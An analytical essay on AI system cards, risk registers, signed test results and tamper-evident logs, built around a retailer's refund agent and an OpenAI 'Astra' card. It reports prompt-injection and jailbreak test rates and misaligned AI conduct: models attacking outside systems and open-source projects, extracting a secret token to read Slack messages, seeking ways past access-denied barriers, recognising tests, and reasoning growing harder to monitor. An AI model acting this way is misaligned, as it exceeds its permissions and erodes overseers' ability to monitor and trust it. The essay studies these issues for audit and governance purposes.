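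The section on internal deployment covers OpenAI's own use of Astra before release. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, in which its earlier models attacked outside systems during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI reports that it encrypted the stored copies of Astra, set up monitoring that can page a human, and required alignment tests before staff could use the model. It also paused any work that did not comply. An auditor with internal access could ask for a list of the paused work and the dates, which the card does not give.

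The test sections have far more numbers, and the retailer would look first at those on prompt injection. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that planted instructions in outside content, up from 96.23%. The result from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, was less reassuring. Its attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario, compared with 27.0% against Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

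Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts. An attack that works 0.21% of the time has a 3.1% chance (1 − 0.9979^15) of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries. Gray Swan also used different attacks and settings, which may explain the rest. At the same rate, an attacker who sends the retailer 400 emails has a 57% chance of at least one success. That falls in band 4 on the retailer's likelihood scale, and the director accepted the risk at band 2. The 57% is only a rough guide because neither test used the retailer's agent, with its own instructions and controls, but it is still a good reason to ask how the release test led to a rating of 2.

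Readers can check the scores on HealthBench, a public test of how well models answer health questions, more fully than the other results. Long answers can earn extra points, so OpenAI publishes a correction for length. On the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the correction. The deduction is 1.47 × 1,185 ÷ 500, or 3.5 points, which gives the published score of 64.7. Anyone with access to the model could also rerun the test. Checking the arithmetic alone would not have revealed the misconfigured run that led OpenAI to revise these scores on 22 September.

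Other numbers are misleading without knowing how the test was done. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. On jailbreaks about high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8%. OpenAI points out that Sol's low score is partly due to the test's design, because the company had instructed attacker models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models.

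The alignment section covers whether the model acts as its users and developer intend. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra and Sol each redo the last step, and used monitoring software to flag misaligned behaviour. The software flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. Because OpenAI published the counts, a reader can estimate the uncertainty in the improvement. If the two counts are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is √(1/34 + 1/73), or 0.21, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 69% for the reduction.

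OpenAI also describes four of the flagged cases. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A reader can judge whether that case deserved a flag, but has to trust OpenAI's software on the cases it did not flag.

One table comes close to the pairing of hazards and guardrails that Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend. OpenAI placed models in realistic workplace software with deliberately ambiguous instructions and measured how often they caused particular harms, with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra leaked data at nearly the same rate without the policy (4.3%) as with it (4.5%). Such figures are rare, and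 they are useful for a risk register because they show how much one control changes one risk.

The section also includes results from outside testers, which are harder for a developer to present favourably. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects that were not part of the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version for three days. Astra often showed in its reasoning that it knew it was being tested, so Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence either way.

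The section on risk levels is the most like a register, because it compares scores with limits and records a decision. OpenAI assigns the levels under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level, and High for biological and chemical risks. For the biological rating, it ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and found Astra above the limit on three. One of the three had 60 multiple-choice questions and a limit of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%), but OpenAI then counted refusals as correct, so as not to underestimate a model that declines dangerous questions, and the score rose to 54 (90%). Readers can follow that step and disagree with it, but the limits are harder to examine. For the newer tests of Critical biological capability, OpenAI set the limits partly by internal discussion and a survey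 of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them was difficult.

The evidence for the cybersecurity rating conflicts in places. A model is rated Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI's experts watched Astra take 29 hours to break into a version of a browser that lacked some protections, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges, but none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. OpenAI is withholding the product names while the makers fix the flaws, so readers cannot reconcile the two results. The conflict matters less than it would if OpenAI had chosen the lower rating, because the higher one brings stricter safeguards.

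### Forty thousand words

With its appendices, the card is about 248,000 characters long, or roughly 40,000 words without the charts. At 240 words a minute, it takes nearly three hours to read, whereas the model cards that Mitchell and colleagues proposed would take a few minutes.

The card can still count as lightweight for OpenAI, which needed most of the test results to decide on the release anyway, but it is a lot of work for the reader. The retailer needs only a few hundred of the 40,000 words, and they are in three places. The prompt-injection results are in the section on robustness, and the rates of unauthorised transactions are under alignment. A passage on safeguards near the end explains that, for some ways of connecting to the model, OpenAI's monitoring can raise an alert but cannot pause the agent. That limit could decide how the retailer connects its refund agent, and a reader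 who stopped after the test results would miss it.

Length also makes it easier to pick up the wrong number. The appendices cover two smaller models and a line of always-on agents, and OpenAI reran updated versions of some tests for the models. The main text gives a rate of 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol trying to get round a blocked command, while the appendix gives 7.3% for the same model on the newer version of the test. Sidhpurwala and colleagues observe that most cards are PDFs or web pages without a common structure, so software cannot easily extract a single field. In a structured file, each result could include its test version, and the length would matter much less.

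The summary at the front is under 1,000 words and lists seven findings. Five of them compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol without giving Astra's absolute level. For example, OpenAI writes that Astra is stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries. According to the alignment section, when Astra met a barrier such as an access-denied error, it still looked for a way around it in 19% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, against 64% for Sol. That is a real improvement, but a buyer also needs to know the 19% figure. Adding the level to each comparison would take perhaps a hundred words. The summary also omits the UK institute's finding about attacks on open-source projects, though it does include the bad news that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

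### What the register has and the card lacks

The retailer could use the Astra card to fill in the cause and event in CS-017, estimate the likelihood from the card's rates, and record the measured effect of one control. The card does not give the impact, which only the retailer knows.

The gaps are larger for OpenAI's own decision to release the model. The card has no named owner. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and that its leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient, but gives no names or dates for either step. The card also doesn't show which options the company rejected. OpenAI explains at some length why it is retiring certain tests, but doesn't say whether it considered a later or narrower release and, if so, why it decided against one.

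The card does give a reason for accepting one risk, the loss of monitorability. OpenAI is confident in releasing Astra despite this loss because Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. This is a marginal comparison against the company's previous model. OpenAI adds that it will not accept further losses beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but it does not state the limit. A risk register would record that limit in its review column, so a later auditor could check whether the company had passed it.

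Some of the missing fields may exist elsewhere. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. Decision-makers used the internal report, and the card informs users, buyers and the public after the decision. Anthropic's cards have a similar public role. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, its card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports tests aligned with the company's safety framework, as well as the risks of prompt injection and of letting a model operate a computer.

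The more ambitious designs include only some of what a risk register records. Gursoy and Kakadiaris include a criterion for recording design decisions, so that a later fault can be traced to the decision and the people responsible, and another for justifying the choice of model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want their card to include governance contacts and the status of each fix. Neither design has a field for who accepted the remaining risk, or why.

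Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest producing two versions of a card from the same data, one for internal use and one for the public. The internal version could hold the owner, the rejected options and the reasons, without exposing staff or weaknesses to outsiders. An auditor with both versions could check that the public one leaves out only what it should.

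## Filling in both documents from engineering controls

If the retailer updates its refund agent every two weeks, somebody has to copy a new version number, test results and an approval date into the register and the card 26 times a year. People tire of this work, and the documents go out of date. Most of these facts already exist in the retailer's delivery pipeline, the software that takes a change from an engineer's computer, tests it and installs it on the live servers. If the pipeline stores each fact as it arises and copies it into the right field, each release fills in much of both documents automatically.

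### One release, step by step

Suppose customers complain that the agent asks for details they have already given. On the morning of 1 October 2026, an engineer adds a sentence to the agent's standing instructions telling it to trust what customers write about their orders. She commits the change to a version control system, which records the author, time and exact wording of every edit.

The pipeline builds a candidate for version 2.4 and runs the release test for CS-017, the register's row on false refunds. It sends the candidate 200 emails with planted instructions, and four of them produce a refund. The retailer's rule allows none, so the pipeline blocks the release and stores the result. The engineer then narrows her sentence to say that the agent may take an order number from the email but must take the price and delivery status from the order system. The second candidate issues no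 false refunds in 200 emails.

The director of customer operations, who owns the risk, receives both results and the changed wording. She approves the release at 15:12 and types a one-sentence reason. At 15:40 the pipeline installs version 2.4 and exports the current daily cap from the payment system. From then on, monitoring software counts the agent's refunds and opens a ticket if there are more than 100 in a day.

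| Step | Record | Register field | Card entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Author, time, changed wording | System and version | Version of the instructions |
| First test | Four false refunds in 200 emails | Evidence that the test can stop a release | Usually nothing |
| Second test | No false refunds in 200 emails | Evidence | Test result and version of the test set |
| Approval | Name, time, reason, the results she received | Owner, treatment, review date | Usually nothing |
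| Deployment | Version, time, exported cap | Status, evidence | Release date, controls in force |
| Monitoring | Refund counts, tickets | Likelihood, at the next review | Known limits, in a later version |

An auditor would learn most from the failed test. CS-017 lists the release test as a control, but until 1 October she had only the retailer's word that a failure would stop a release. She also needs to see every failed attempt. If the engineer had needed 15 attempts to pass the same 200 emails, the final wording might suit only those emails, and the final zero would mean less.

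The release also shows that the row's review trigger is too narrow. CS-017 requires a review "at any change of model", but version 2.4 uses the same model as version 2.3, and one new sentence in the instructions let through four attacks. The trigger should also cover changes to the instructions and the agent's tools. The pipeline can enforce this because both are files under version control.

Every record in the table needs to include the identifier CS-017. Otherwise, the retailer saves time by leaving the auditor to match test files and tickets to risks by hand.

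### The card as a structured file

Software developers call this approach documentation as code. They keep a document as a structured file beside the program, and the pipeline fills it in and checks it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose it for system cards. They write the card in JSON, a text format that software can read, and define it with a JSON Schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a file must contain and the type of value each may hold.

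While the pipeline builds and deploys a system, automated jobs fetch each field from where the company already keeps it. The model's version and test results come from the model registry, hosting details from configuration files, filter thresholds from the filters' settings, and hazards from the issue tracker. The pipeline then checks the finished file against the schema, signs it, labels it with the release number and converts it to a web page for human readers.

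Part of the retailer's card for version 2.4 might look like this:

```json
{
  "system": "Refund agent",
  "version": "2.4",
  "released": "2026-10-01",
  "intended_use": "Answer emails about orders and issue refunds",
  "hazards": [
    {
      "id": "CS-017",
      "control": "Release test with planted instructions",
      "test_set": "planted-emails-6",
      "emails": 200,
      "false_refunds": 0,
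      "owner": "Director of customer operations"
    }
  ]
}
```

The schema would include a line that makes the hazard's fields compulsory:

```json
"required": ["id", "control", "test_set", "emails", "false_refunds", "owner"]
```

If the test job crashes and delivers no result, the card fails the check, and the retailer can also set the pipeline to hold back the release. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest several such gates. A company could block a deployment if the card has no security contact, a hazard has no mitigation status, or the guardrails are older than those in the previous release. The register can draw on the same file, and the public version of the card can omit the owner.

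A structured file also makes two releases easy to compare. Between versions 2.3 and 2.4, a comparison tool would show a new version number, a new date and the same 200 emails. If the engineer had passed the test by deleting the four emails that caused trouble, the tool would show the count falling to 196, which an auditor comparing two long PDFs might never notice.

The schema checks only the form of an entry, so a wrong number passes, and so does "To be confirmed" as the intended use. The proposal is also at an early stage. The proof of concept is a script that combines data files from each stage of the build with a template to produce a web page, and the paper includes no trial of whether teams that work this way keep their cards accurate. Red Hat has published a card for Ask Red Hat, a chatbot for its subscribers, and hopes that a standard schema will let buyers run automated policy checks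 and compare competing systems. That would require other companies to adopt the same schema.

### Cards for each run

Generating cards from code predates Red Hat's proposal. *DAG Card is the new Model Card* (2021) argued that for many practical purposes a company should document the whole pipeline rather than the model, because the steps before and after training matter so much in real use. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a chart of steps in which each step waits for the ones it depends on and none leads back to an earlier step. The paper came with software that generates a card from the pipeline's code.

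*Reasonable Scale Machine Learning with Open-Source Metaflow* (Tagliabue, Bowne-Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the same feature in Metaflow, a tool that began at Netflix. A programmer adds one line above a step, and Metaflow produces a card for each run. It can also store every variable in the run, including the datasets, settings and model, so that anyone with access can later retrieve the exact state of the system.

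This would make the retailer's evidence field much stronger. Instead of "tested before release", CS-017 could point to a numbered run, where the auditor could see the 200 emails and their replies. She could also try to repeat the run, although a language model's answers vary and the supplier may have changed the model since. A person would still have to describe the pipeline's purpose for the card. In the 2021 software, that description came from a programmer's comment in the code.

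### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. Companies usually write it in SPDX or CycloneDX, two machine-readable formats. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with partner agencies in July 2026, sets out the fields that any such list should contain.

AI systems need extra fields. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 voluntary fields in seven groups. They cover each model's name and version, where each dataset came from, which security controls the system has, and who compiled the list, when and with what tool. They also include the signature of whoever compiled it.

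A bill of materials is most useful when something goes wrong with a component. If researchers announce a flaw in a library that reads email attachments, the retailer can search its bills, find that the refund agent uses that library, and open a row in the register the same day. The working group warns that companies also need to connect the bill to tools that scan for known flaws.

The list would have two gaps for the refund agent. The first is the model's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. The retailer calls the model over the internet and never holds the file, so under the G7 guidance it should mark the hash as unknown. It can record only the supplier's version name, and must trust the supplier not to change the model without changing the name.

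The second gap concerns the agent's power to act. The working group discussed a field for a system's level of autonomy and recognised that it would help people judge the damage from a compromise, but left it out, partly because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways. There is therefore no separate field for the most important fact about the refund agent, that it can pay out £50 without anyone's approval.

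Test results fit poorly as well. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with a set of security checks for language models. As of October 2025, SPDX could hold short benchmark summaries, but neither format had dedicated fields for the set-up and outcome of tests on a running model. The results from the 200 emails would have to go in the system card.

Some AI bills of materials are also weaker evidence than they look. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used a generator that builds a CycloneDX file from the public information about a model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, including its model card. The study checked that each file was readable and had the expected fields, which does not test whether the contents are true. If an auditor finds the same claim in such a bill and in the model card, the bill does not independently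 confirm the card, because the generator copied the claim from it.

### Signed results

Nothing described so far stops an engineer from typing "0" into the results file. With an attestation, the process that produces a result signs it with a key that the engineer does not have. Anyone can check the signature, and it stops matching if somebody edits the result.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that protects its contents from the computer's owner. A script inside the area loads the model and the test data, computes the hash of each, runs the test and works out the score. The processor then signs the three together:

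Sign(h(*M*), h(*D*), *A*)

Here h is the hash function, *M* the model, *D* the test data and *A* the accuracy. The signature also covers a fingerprint of the script, so a reader can tell which code produced the score. If a developer later swaps the model, the data or the score, the signature is no longer valid. The reader has to trust the processor's maker, and researchers have broken into such environments before.

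Attesting accuracy tests added at most 0.35% to their running time on the six small models that Duddu and colleagues tried. Attesting each prediction individually added proportionally far more, because the predictions were so quick. For the smallest model, a prediction took 0.75 milliseconds and the attestation added 29.67. When the processor attested a signing key once and the software then signed each prediction with that key, the added time fell to 0.88 milliseconds. (The paper's table lists this as 1.17%, but 0.88 is 117% of 0.75.) A 30-millisecond delay would not matter for a refund email. It is less certain that the method would add so little time for large language models, since the largest model tested took up 59 megabytes and Duddu and colleagues left graphics processors for later work.

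*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) relies on a neutral platform instead of special hardware. Engineers send the platform their data, a starting model and settings, and the platform trains the model. It hashes all inputs and outputs and produces a signed bill of materials in CycloneDX format. In the paper's tests, it detected every unauthorised change to the files. Engineers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype handles only a few standard kinds of training job and does not yet cover deployment, the step the retailer cares about.

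Duddu and colleagues state that an attestation guarantees that a computation took place, but not that it was correct or well chosen. A signed result for version 2.4 would show that 200 emails produced no false refunds, but the emails might be too weak to test the agent properly. Because a language model's answers vary, the engineer might also have run the test many times and kept the best result. If the agent issues a false refund for 1% of planted emails, it has a 13% chance (0.99^200) of passing all 200. In ten separate runs, the chance of at least one clean result is 76%, and that result would carry a valid signature. The auditor therefore needs a record of every run, in a log that nobody can edit without detection.

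### A log that reveals changes

The usual way to build such a log is to chain its entries together with hashes. Call the entries *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, and let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a number of 256 bits. Each entry gets a hash that depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

The sign ‖ means that the two are joined end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

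For example, a toy hash function starts from 7. For each entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the entry and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The first two entries are the numbers of false refunds in the first and second tests, and the third is 1 for the director's approval. Somebody later changes the 4 false refunds to 0 to hide the failed test.

| Entry | Original | Its hash | After the change | Its hash |
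|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 4 | 74 | 0 | 70 |
| Second test | 0 | 61 | 0 | 21 |
| Approval | 1 | 29 | 1 | 17 |

Changing only the first entry changed all three hashes. In a chain of any length, replacing *e*ₖ changes *h*ₖ and every hash after it, because each hash takes the previous one as part of its input. A reader who has the entries and a trustworthy copy of the last hash can recompute the chain and check whether the last hash matches.

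The argument fails only if two different inputs give the same hash. This is easy to arrange with the toy function. After changing the first entry to 0, a forger could change the second to 40, which would make the second hash 61 again and leave every later hash unchanged. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, and a search by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts.

However, the retailer owns the log, so it does not need to find such a pair. It can change the first entry and recompute every later hash, which takes a laptop seconds even for a million short entries. The new chain is as consistent as the old one. The retailer can also delete the last few entries without leaving any sign of damage.

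To prevent both, the retailer has to store the latest hash with somebody else. It could send the hash each evening to its outside auditor, who records it with the date. The hash is 32 bytes long and reveals practically nothing about the entries. If the retailer later rewrites or removes an entry made before the hash was sent, recomputing the chain no longer gives the hash the auditor holds. The retailer can still alter entries made since it last sent a hash, so it should send hashes more often around a release.

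Lodged hashes also expose backdating. The director's acceptance of the remaining risk in CS-017 is dated 14 September. If that date is genuine, the hash lodged that evening should cover the entry. If the entry first appears in the chain between the hashes of 1 and 2 October, somebody wrote it more than two weeks late.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the engineer ran the test ten times and logged only one run, the chain would still pass verification. One remedy is to make it impossible for the event to happen without being logged, as AIBoMGen does by running every training job itself. Another is to compare the log with records that the retailer does not control. The retailer's model supplier charges per call, so the invoice for 1 October should show about ten times as many calls from the test system as one run would make.

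### Fields that need a decision

The pipeline can fill in versions, test results, dates and release approvals more reliably than people can, but it cannot work out the intended use from the code. Even if the refund agent's software can handle orders from business customers well, the retailer still has to decide whether it wants the agent to handle them. Vandendriessche and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier proposal for AI bills of materials, which relied on developers to describe the intended use, possible misuse and limitations honestly.

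Language models can draft this text, but early results are mixed. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) judged just over half of its generated cards fully correct. *AIGen* (2026), which generates bills of materials, did better on structured fields than on prose. Even an accurate draft only describes what the system seems to be for until someone with the authority to set the intended use adopts it.

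New risks also require a person's judgment. If an update lets the agent issue store credit, which the daily cap doesn't cover, the release test for CS-017 will still pass because it counts only refunds. But the pipeline can detect that the agent's list of tools has grown and hold the release until someone adds a row to the register or explains why none is needed. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a gentler version of this, a tool that nudges data scientists to think about the topics of a model card while they are developing the model.

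The pipeline should not automate the decision to accept a residual risk by lowering the likelihood score whenever the release test passes, because the test is too small to justify the lower score. If each planted email succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no false refunds in 200 emails is (1 − *p*)^200. That chance is still 5% when *p* is 1.5%, so a clean test is compatible with any rate up to about 1.5%. The director rated the likelihood at 2, which means at most a 10% chance of a successful attack in a year. Against an attacker who sends 400 emails, that requires a success rate below about 0.026% per email. To support such a rate with the same confidence, the retailer would need a clean result on roughly 11,400 emails, all as well crafted as the attacker's.

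The director may still have good reasons for her rating. Perhaps she expects few attackers to try, or trusts the fraud team to notice them. She should record those reasons in the register herself. The pipeline can record that she approved version 2.4 at 15:12, but not whether she thought about it. However, if an auditor sees that she approved 14 releases in a row, each within 20 seconds of receiving the results, that may suggest she didn't.

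### The risk of documenting only what is measured

Documents made this way tend to contain only what the pipeline already measures. The retailer counts false refunds because a test for them exists, but nobody has built a test for wrongly refused refunds, and a customer who gives up leaves little trace. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) raises a related limit, that model cards and similar documents mainly describe how a system is set up, not what happened to individual pieces of data as they passed through it. A customer with a complaint about one refund would learn nothing about that refund from the card for version 2.4, however complete it was.

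Automation could even make the problem worse. Missing entries are often obvious in a register that people fill in by hand, but a generated card with every field complete and a valid signature looks finished. A busy reader may take it as proof that somebody thought about everything that matters.

Filling in the documents by hand is usually worse, though. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* found that both the effort put into documentation and its quality fell short despite the interest in it, and that missing documentation led to hidden assumptions and lost knowledge about key decisions. Engineers who no longer have to copy version numbers at least have more time for the entries that need thought.

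Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on which comes first, the list of risks or the list of tests. If the retailer generates its register from its tests, every row has evidence and nothing seems to be missing. If people write the rows first and the pipeline then attaches any results it has, the gaps show up as rows with an empty evidence field. The retailer might find that it has tests for seven of its twelve risks, but none for wrongly refused refunds. It could then ask a member of staff to read 50 refusals a week and enter the number of mistakes in that row.

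## Experiments on writing and reading cards

The retailer's pipeline copies facts that its software has already stored in labelled fields. Many teams have only a folder of code, settings files and perhaps a paper, and several research groups have tried having a language model write the card from those. Other groups have tested whether cards change what their readers do. A card is of little use in an audit if its contents are wrong or its readers ignore it.

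### Writing a card from files

NVIDIA, the chip maker, offers a generator that works in three stages:

1. The user gives the tool a web address or uploads files. The software splits them into short passages and sorts these into documentation, settings and code.
2. The software searches each group for passages relevant to the card's fields. A language model writes the entries from those passages, following guides on what each field should contain, and a further step checks the answers.
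3. The software puts the entries into a template, and the user can edit the card before publishing it.

The whole process takes about a minute. NVIDIA tested the tool on public models, counting a field as complete if it had meaningful content and measuring accuracy over the completed fields only. The tool completed 91% of fields and got 76% of those right, so about 69% of all fields had a correct entry (0.91 × 0.76). These are the vendor's own figures, and the breakdown by model doesn't quite match the total. It shows accuracy of about 80% or more in every row, which cannot average 76% unless the total includes other results.

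NVIDIA then deleted every PDF, Markdown and text file from the folders of five models and ran the tool on what was left. Completion fell to 61% and accuracy to 28%, though the 28% is not directly comparable with the earlier accuracy figure because it covers only the fields that testers could verify. NVIDIA states that the tool marks a field "not found" rather than guessing, but it seems to guess fairly often. If the 28% counts blanks as errors, and the tool filled the verifiable fields as often as the others, 46% of its entries were right (28 ÷ 61). If the 28% excludes blanks, 28% of its entries were right.

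Code and settings can show how large a model is and what inputs it takes, but they usually don't show whom it is for or why its developers left out a dataset. The documents that NVIDIA deleted contained facts like these, and the generator would also have lacked them if nobody had ever written them down. Such a tool could not work out from the refund agent's code why the director accepted the remaining risk in CS-017.

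### CardGen

*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes CardGen, an early tool for generating cards. It also presents a dataset for work on such tools, made up of 4,829 model cards from Hugging Face and the papers and code descriptions that the cards link to.

CardGen works through 31 questions about a model. For each, a language model picks the sections of the sources most likely to help and drafts a guess at the answer. The software searches for passages that resemble the guess, and the model writes the final answer from them. Liu and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. One skipped the choice of sections, which made little difference. The other pasted in the passages without rewriting them, and GPT-3.5 rated its cards less readable than CardGen's in at least 94% of comparisons.

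In the main test, two annotators ranked eight cards for each of 50 models without knowing who or what had written each card. CardGen, running on different language models, wrote seven of the cards, and a person wrote the other. The best card scored 8 and the worst scored 1.

| Criterion | Person | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 |
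| Objectivity | 2.03 | 7.16 | 6.33 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 6.21 |
| Quality of references | 6.13 | 6.75 | 5.40 |

The human cards scored best on accuracy, by a narrow margin, but badly on completeness. Some of the completeness gap comes from the set-up. Annotators judged completeness against CardGen's own 31 questions, and the human cards averaged about 700 words, compared with about 4,000 for CardGen's with GPT-3.5. Hugging Face staff, not the models' developers, wrote the human cards for models that arrived without one, so they too were probably working from public documents. The test therefore compares a language model with a careful outsider, and does not show how either compares with a developer who knows what happened.

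### Blanks and errors

A field in a generated card can be blank even though someone recorded the fact. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write cards for 2,541 models and datasets from their papers alone. They compared the results with reference cards that also drew on the code and the Hugging Face pages. The best model filled 79% of the fields that were filled in the reference model cards. On average, the ten models did well on plain facts such as a model's architecture, but filled fewer than half of the fields on ethical considerations.

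Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model was overlooking facts scattered through long documents. Papers rarely discuss ethics at length, and they found that the models left more blanks where the sources contained less information, but adding the code descriptions and Hugging Face pages changed the judges' scores by less than 0.02. Language models also wrote the reference cards, and people graded only a sample of 100, so some of the "missing" facts may never have been in the sources. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably overlook fewer facts.

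Judges gave GPT-5-Mini's model cards 4.28 out of 5 for quality, the second-best score, although the model filled in only 22% of the reference fields, so a reader could not have spotted the gaps from the quality of the writing.

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* helps distinguish facts that a generator overlooked from facts missing from its sources. The generator wrote cards for 48 popular Hugging Face models from their papers, settings and other files. The researchers then counted the blank sections in these cards and in the developers' own.

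| Section | Blank in developers' cards | Blank in generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation of test data | 36 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Preparation of training data | 20 | 7 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Results by combination of groups | 44 | 41 |

The generator filled in many sections on data preparation that the developers had left blank, probably using the papers. It did worse on training datasets and caveats, which some developers seem to have recorded only in the card. Mitchell and colleagues had made results for combinations of groups, such as older women, central to the original model card, but almost nobody had run those tests, so the generator usually had no results to report.

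The study also used two language models to check each section against the files that the card cited, with a third settling disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, and errors in one to three of the 34 sections in each of the others. About 60% of the errors misreported a source, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset, and another 23% were unsupported claims. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand. The models were also given only the files that each card cited, so they could not detect relevant files that the generator had not used.

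Some of the errors came from the sources. The paper on the language model BLOOM gives a vocabulary of 250,680 items, but the settings file gives 250,880. The generated card gave 250,880 and cited both sources for it. A generator that flagged this conflict would be more useful to an auditor than one that chose a number without mentioning the conflict.

In another experiment from the same study, a language model added claims while rearranging the 48 original cards into a standard template, despite instructions to add nothing. The researchers had to correct 147 of 1,440 sections. Most of the additions were in descriptive sections such as intended users and ethical considerations, where the model inferred intentions that the developer had never stated. Readers of a company's card could mistake an invented intended user for one the company had chosen.

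### What readers do with a card

In 2021, Karen Boyd studied machine-learning engineers as readers of datasheets, which describe a dataset and how its makers collected it. The title of her paper, which *Right the docs* (2023) cites in its work on voice datasets, gives her finding that datasheets "help ML engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data". Later experiments also asked readers to make a recommendation or a choice.

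*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested a document closer to a system card. The card is a short visual summary of a system's purpose, data, benefits, risks, safeguards and risk level under the EU AI Act. The 235 participants, all living in the United States, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each read the card for one system and a longer report for another. One system let supermarket customers pay by face recognition, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words supporting or opposing the system.

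Two of the researchers, who did not know which document each writer had used, scored the emails from 1 to 5. All three groups finished faster and wrote better emails with the card. The card and the report covered the same topics, so the experiment shows the benefit of a shorter, clearer format, but not how readers would do without any document. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which people without technical training found longer model cards harder to understand, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading a short one.

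Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied a choice between models in *RiskRAG*. Their software drafts a risk report for a model by collecting risks from the cards of similar models and from reports of real incidents, then matching those risks to likely uses and safeguards. In a preliminary study, 50 developers each wrote to their manager for permission to use a model in hiring, and 74% preferred the drafted report to the risk sections of the model's original card.

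The main study had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for a media company, either to describe photographs or to write subtitles, and explained their choice. They then read about a real incident, along with either the original cards' risk sections or the drafted reports, and could change their minds. Each participant did this once with each kind of document. With the drafted reports, developers and designers named more risks and gave better explanations, according to three researchers who scored them. The media professionals' explanations also improved, but not by a statistically significant amount.

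The effect on the choice of model was small. Among developers, 31 people (82%) switched models after reading the drafted reports and 29 (76%) after reading the original cards. Among designers, 28 switched after reading the drafted reports and 25 after reading the original cards. Media professionals did not switch more often with the drafted reports. Every participant had also read about a disturbing incident, such as software that labelled a Black couple as gorillas. No group chose again after reading only about the incident, so the study cannot show how many would have switched without any risk document. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading, which Rao and colleagues link to more careful thinking. Their confidence fell further with the drafted reports, but that difference could be due to chance.

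Rao and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of models with no clearly right choice, so their study can show that people argued better but not that they made better decisions. Their software's reports also list risks that similar models have had, which are not test results for the model in question. These lists are a good way to find rows for a risk register, but they leave the evidence field empty.

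### From readers to auditors

None of these experiments used practising auditors or gave participants a risk register. The participants closest to auditors were the 65 compliance experts recruited online for Bogucka's study. They rated their own knowledge of the task at 3.49 out of 5, barely above the developers' 3.38. The tasks were much shorter than an audit, and participants had no logs or test files to compare with the documents.

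No one in these experiments had a reason to hide anything. The researchers prepared the documents to inform their readers and scored the answers largely on how well participants used what they had read. A clear restatement of a card's claims would therefore have scored just as well if the claims had been false.

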